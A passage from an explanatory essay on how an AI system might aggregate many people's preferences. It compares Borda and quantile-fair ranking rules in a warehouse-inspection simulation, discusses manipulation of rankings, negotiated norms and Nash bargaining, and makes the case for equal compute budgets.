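Because there are infinitely many policies to rank, Alamdari and colleagues describe each one by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a solid shape with many dimensions. A policy's score for a person is the share of the shape's volume made up of policies that the person likes less. A Borda count adds up these scores across people, while a "quantile-fair" rule makes the lowest score as high as possible. They prove that some policy always scores at least 1/e, about 37 percent, for everyone, however many people there are.

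The rules were tested in a simulation in which an AI can inspect one of five warehouses at a time to prevent accidents. Each person cares about certain warehouses, and the simulation multiplies each person's losses by a random factor. The Gini index in the table measures inequality between people's results, where 0 means perfect equality. Higher Nash welfare is better.

| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Nash welfare, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
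|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum of utilities | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Best result for the worst-off | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Quantile-fair | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The AI that maximised the sum almost ignored one person. The ranking rules did much better, but the test favours them because it rescales everyone's results to run from 0 to 1, which treats the random factors as noise. If a factor reflected a real difference, such as an accident hurting one person four times as much, a rule that discarded it would ignore the most important fact about the case.

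Rankings also depend on how the designer lists the options. Suppose the AI chooses between two actions, and a policy takes each half the time. Someone who wants the first action prefers this policy to half of all policies. If the designer lists the first action twice under different names, that person prefers the same policy to only a quarter of all policies.

People can misreport rankings too. Alamdari and colleagues expect manipulation to be difficult if the AI learns the rankings from behaviour, because a person would have to act in a way that produced exactly the right false ranking. Fickinger and colleagues' results suggest that a computer could often work out how to do this. But they studied a different method, and the liar in their study knew what everybody else had shown the AI, so the question is still open for ranking rules.

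### Should an AI add up preferences at all?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject aggregate preferences as the goal for AI, whatever the weights, partly because people's answers may not show what a model ought to do. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but that doesn't show that the model ought to reproduce them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders could have a veto. Similarly, if most raters of a model's answers don't notice insults to a minority, counting every rater equally will produce a model that insults the minority. They recommend giving more say to the people the harm would affect.

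Equal budgets don't solve this problem. A token auction would let users outbid a copyright holder, who has no more tokens than anyone else.

The negotiated norms that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer would depend on each AI's role. They are easier to discuss than a formula for comparing everyone's utility, and an AI needs less information to follow them. Where people haven't reached an agreement, the AI could follow the norms they would probably have agreed on.

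Negotiation can favour the wealthy as well, since the side that can more easily walk away gets better terms. In the example where Ada paid for three quarters of the service, John Nash's bargaining rule picks the outcome that maximises Ada's gain from sharing multiplied by Ben's. Ada then gets a utility of about 3.18 and Ben 1.24, so Ada does even better than in the market. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that an agreement is fair only if the parties start from a fair position, but they don't say what that position is. Equal budgets are one answer. The two approaches can also be combined, with norms ruling out harmful uses and a token market dividing the scarce computing time among the remaining uses.

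### Will the people who paid accept equal budgets?

Ada gets 2.28 with equal budgets but 3 on her own, so she would refuse equal budgets unless sharing raised total output by at least 32 percent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that any AI company would build an impartial planner, and the same doubt applies to equal budgets.

An AI could guarantee Ada what she could get alone and otherwise use equal weights, as the constrained planner does. Ben then gets 1.47 instead of the market's 1.34. The improvement is small because Ada would do so well alone. She also gains nothing by joining, so a real agreement would have to leave her some of the gain.

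Governments can also change what owners can do if they refuse to share. If a permit for a data centre required the owner to share part of its capacity through equal budgets, an owner who refused would have no data centre. When taxpayers fund the system, no private investor can withdraw from it, and equal budgets are much easier to defend.

Companies already use equal budgets on a small scale. A subscription with a fixed monthly allowance gives the same budget to everyone who pays the same price. People who can't afford it get no budget unless somebody else pays.
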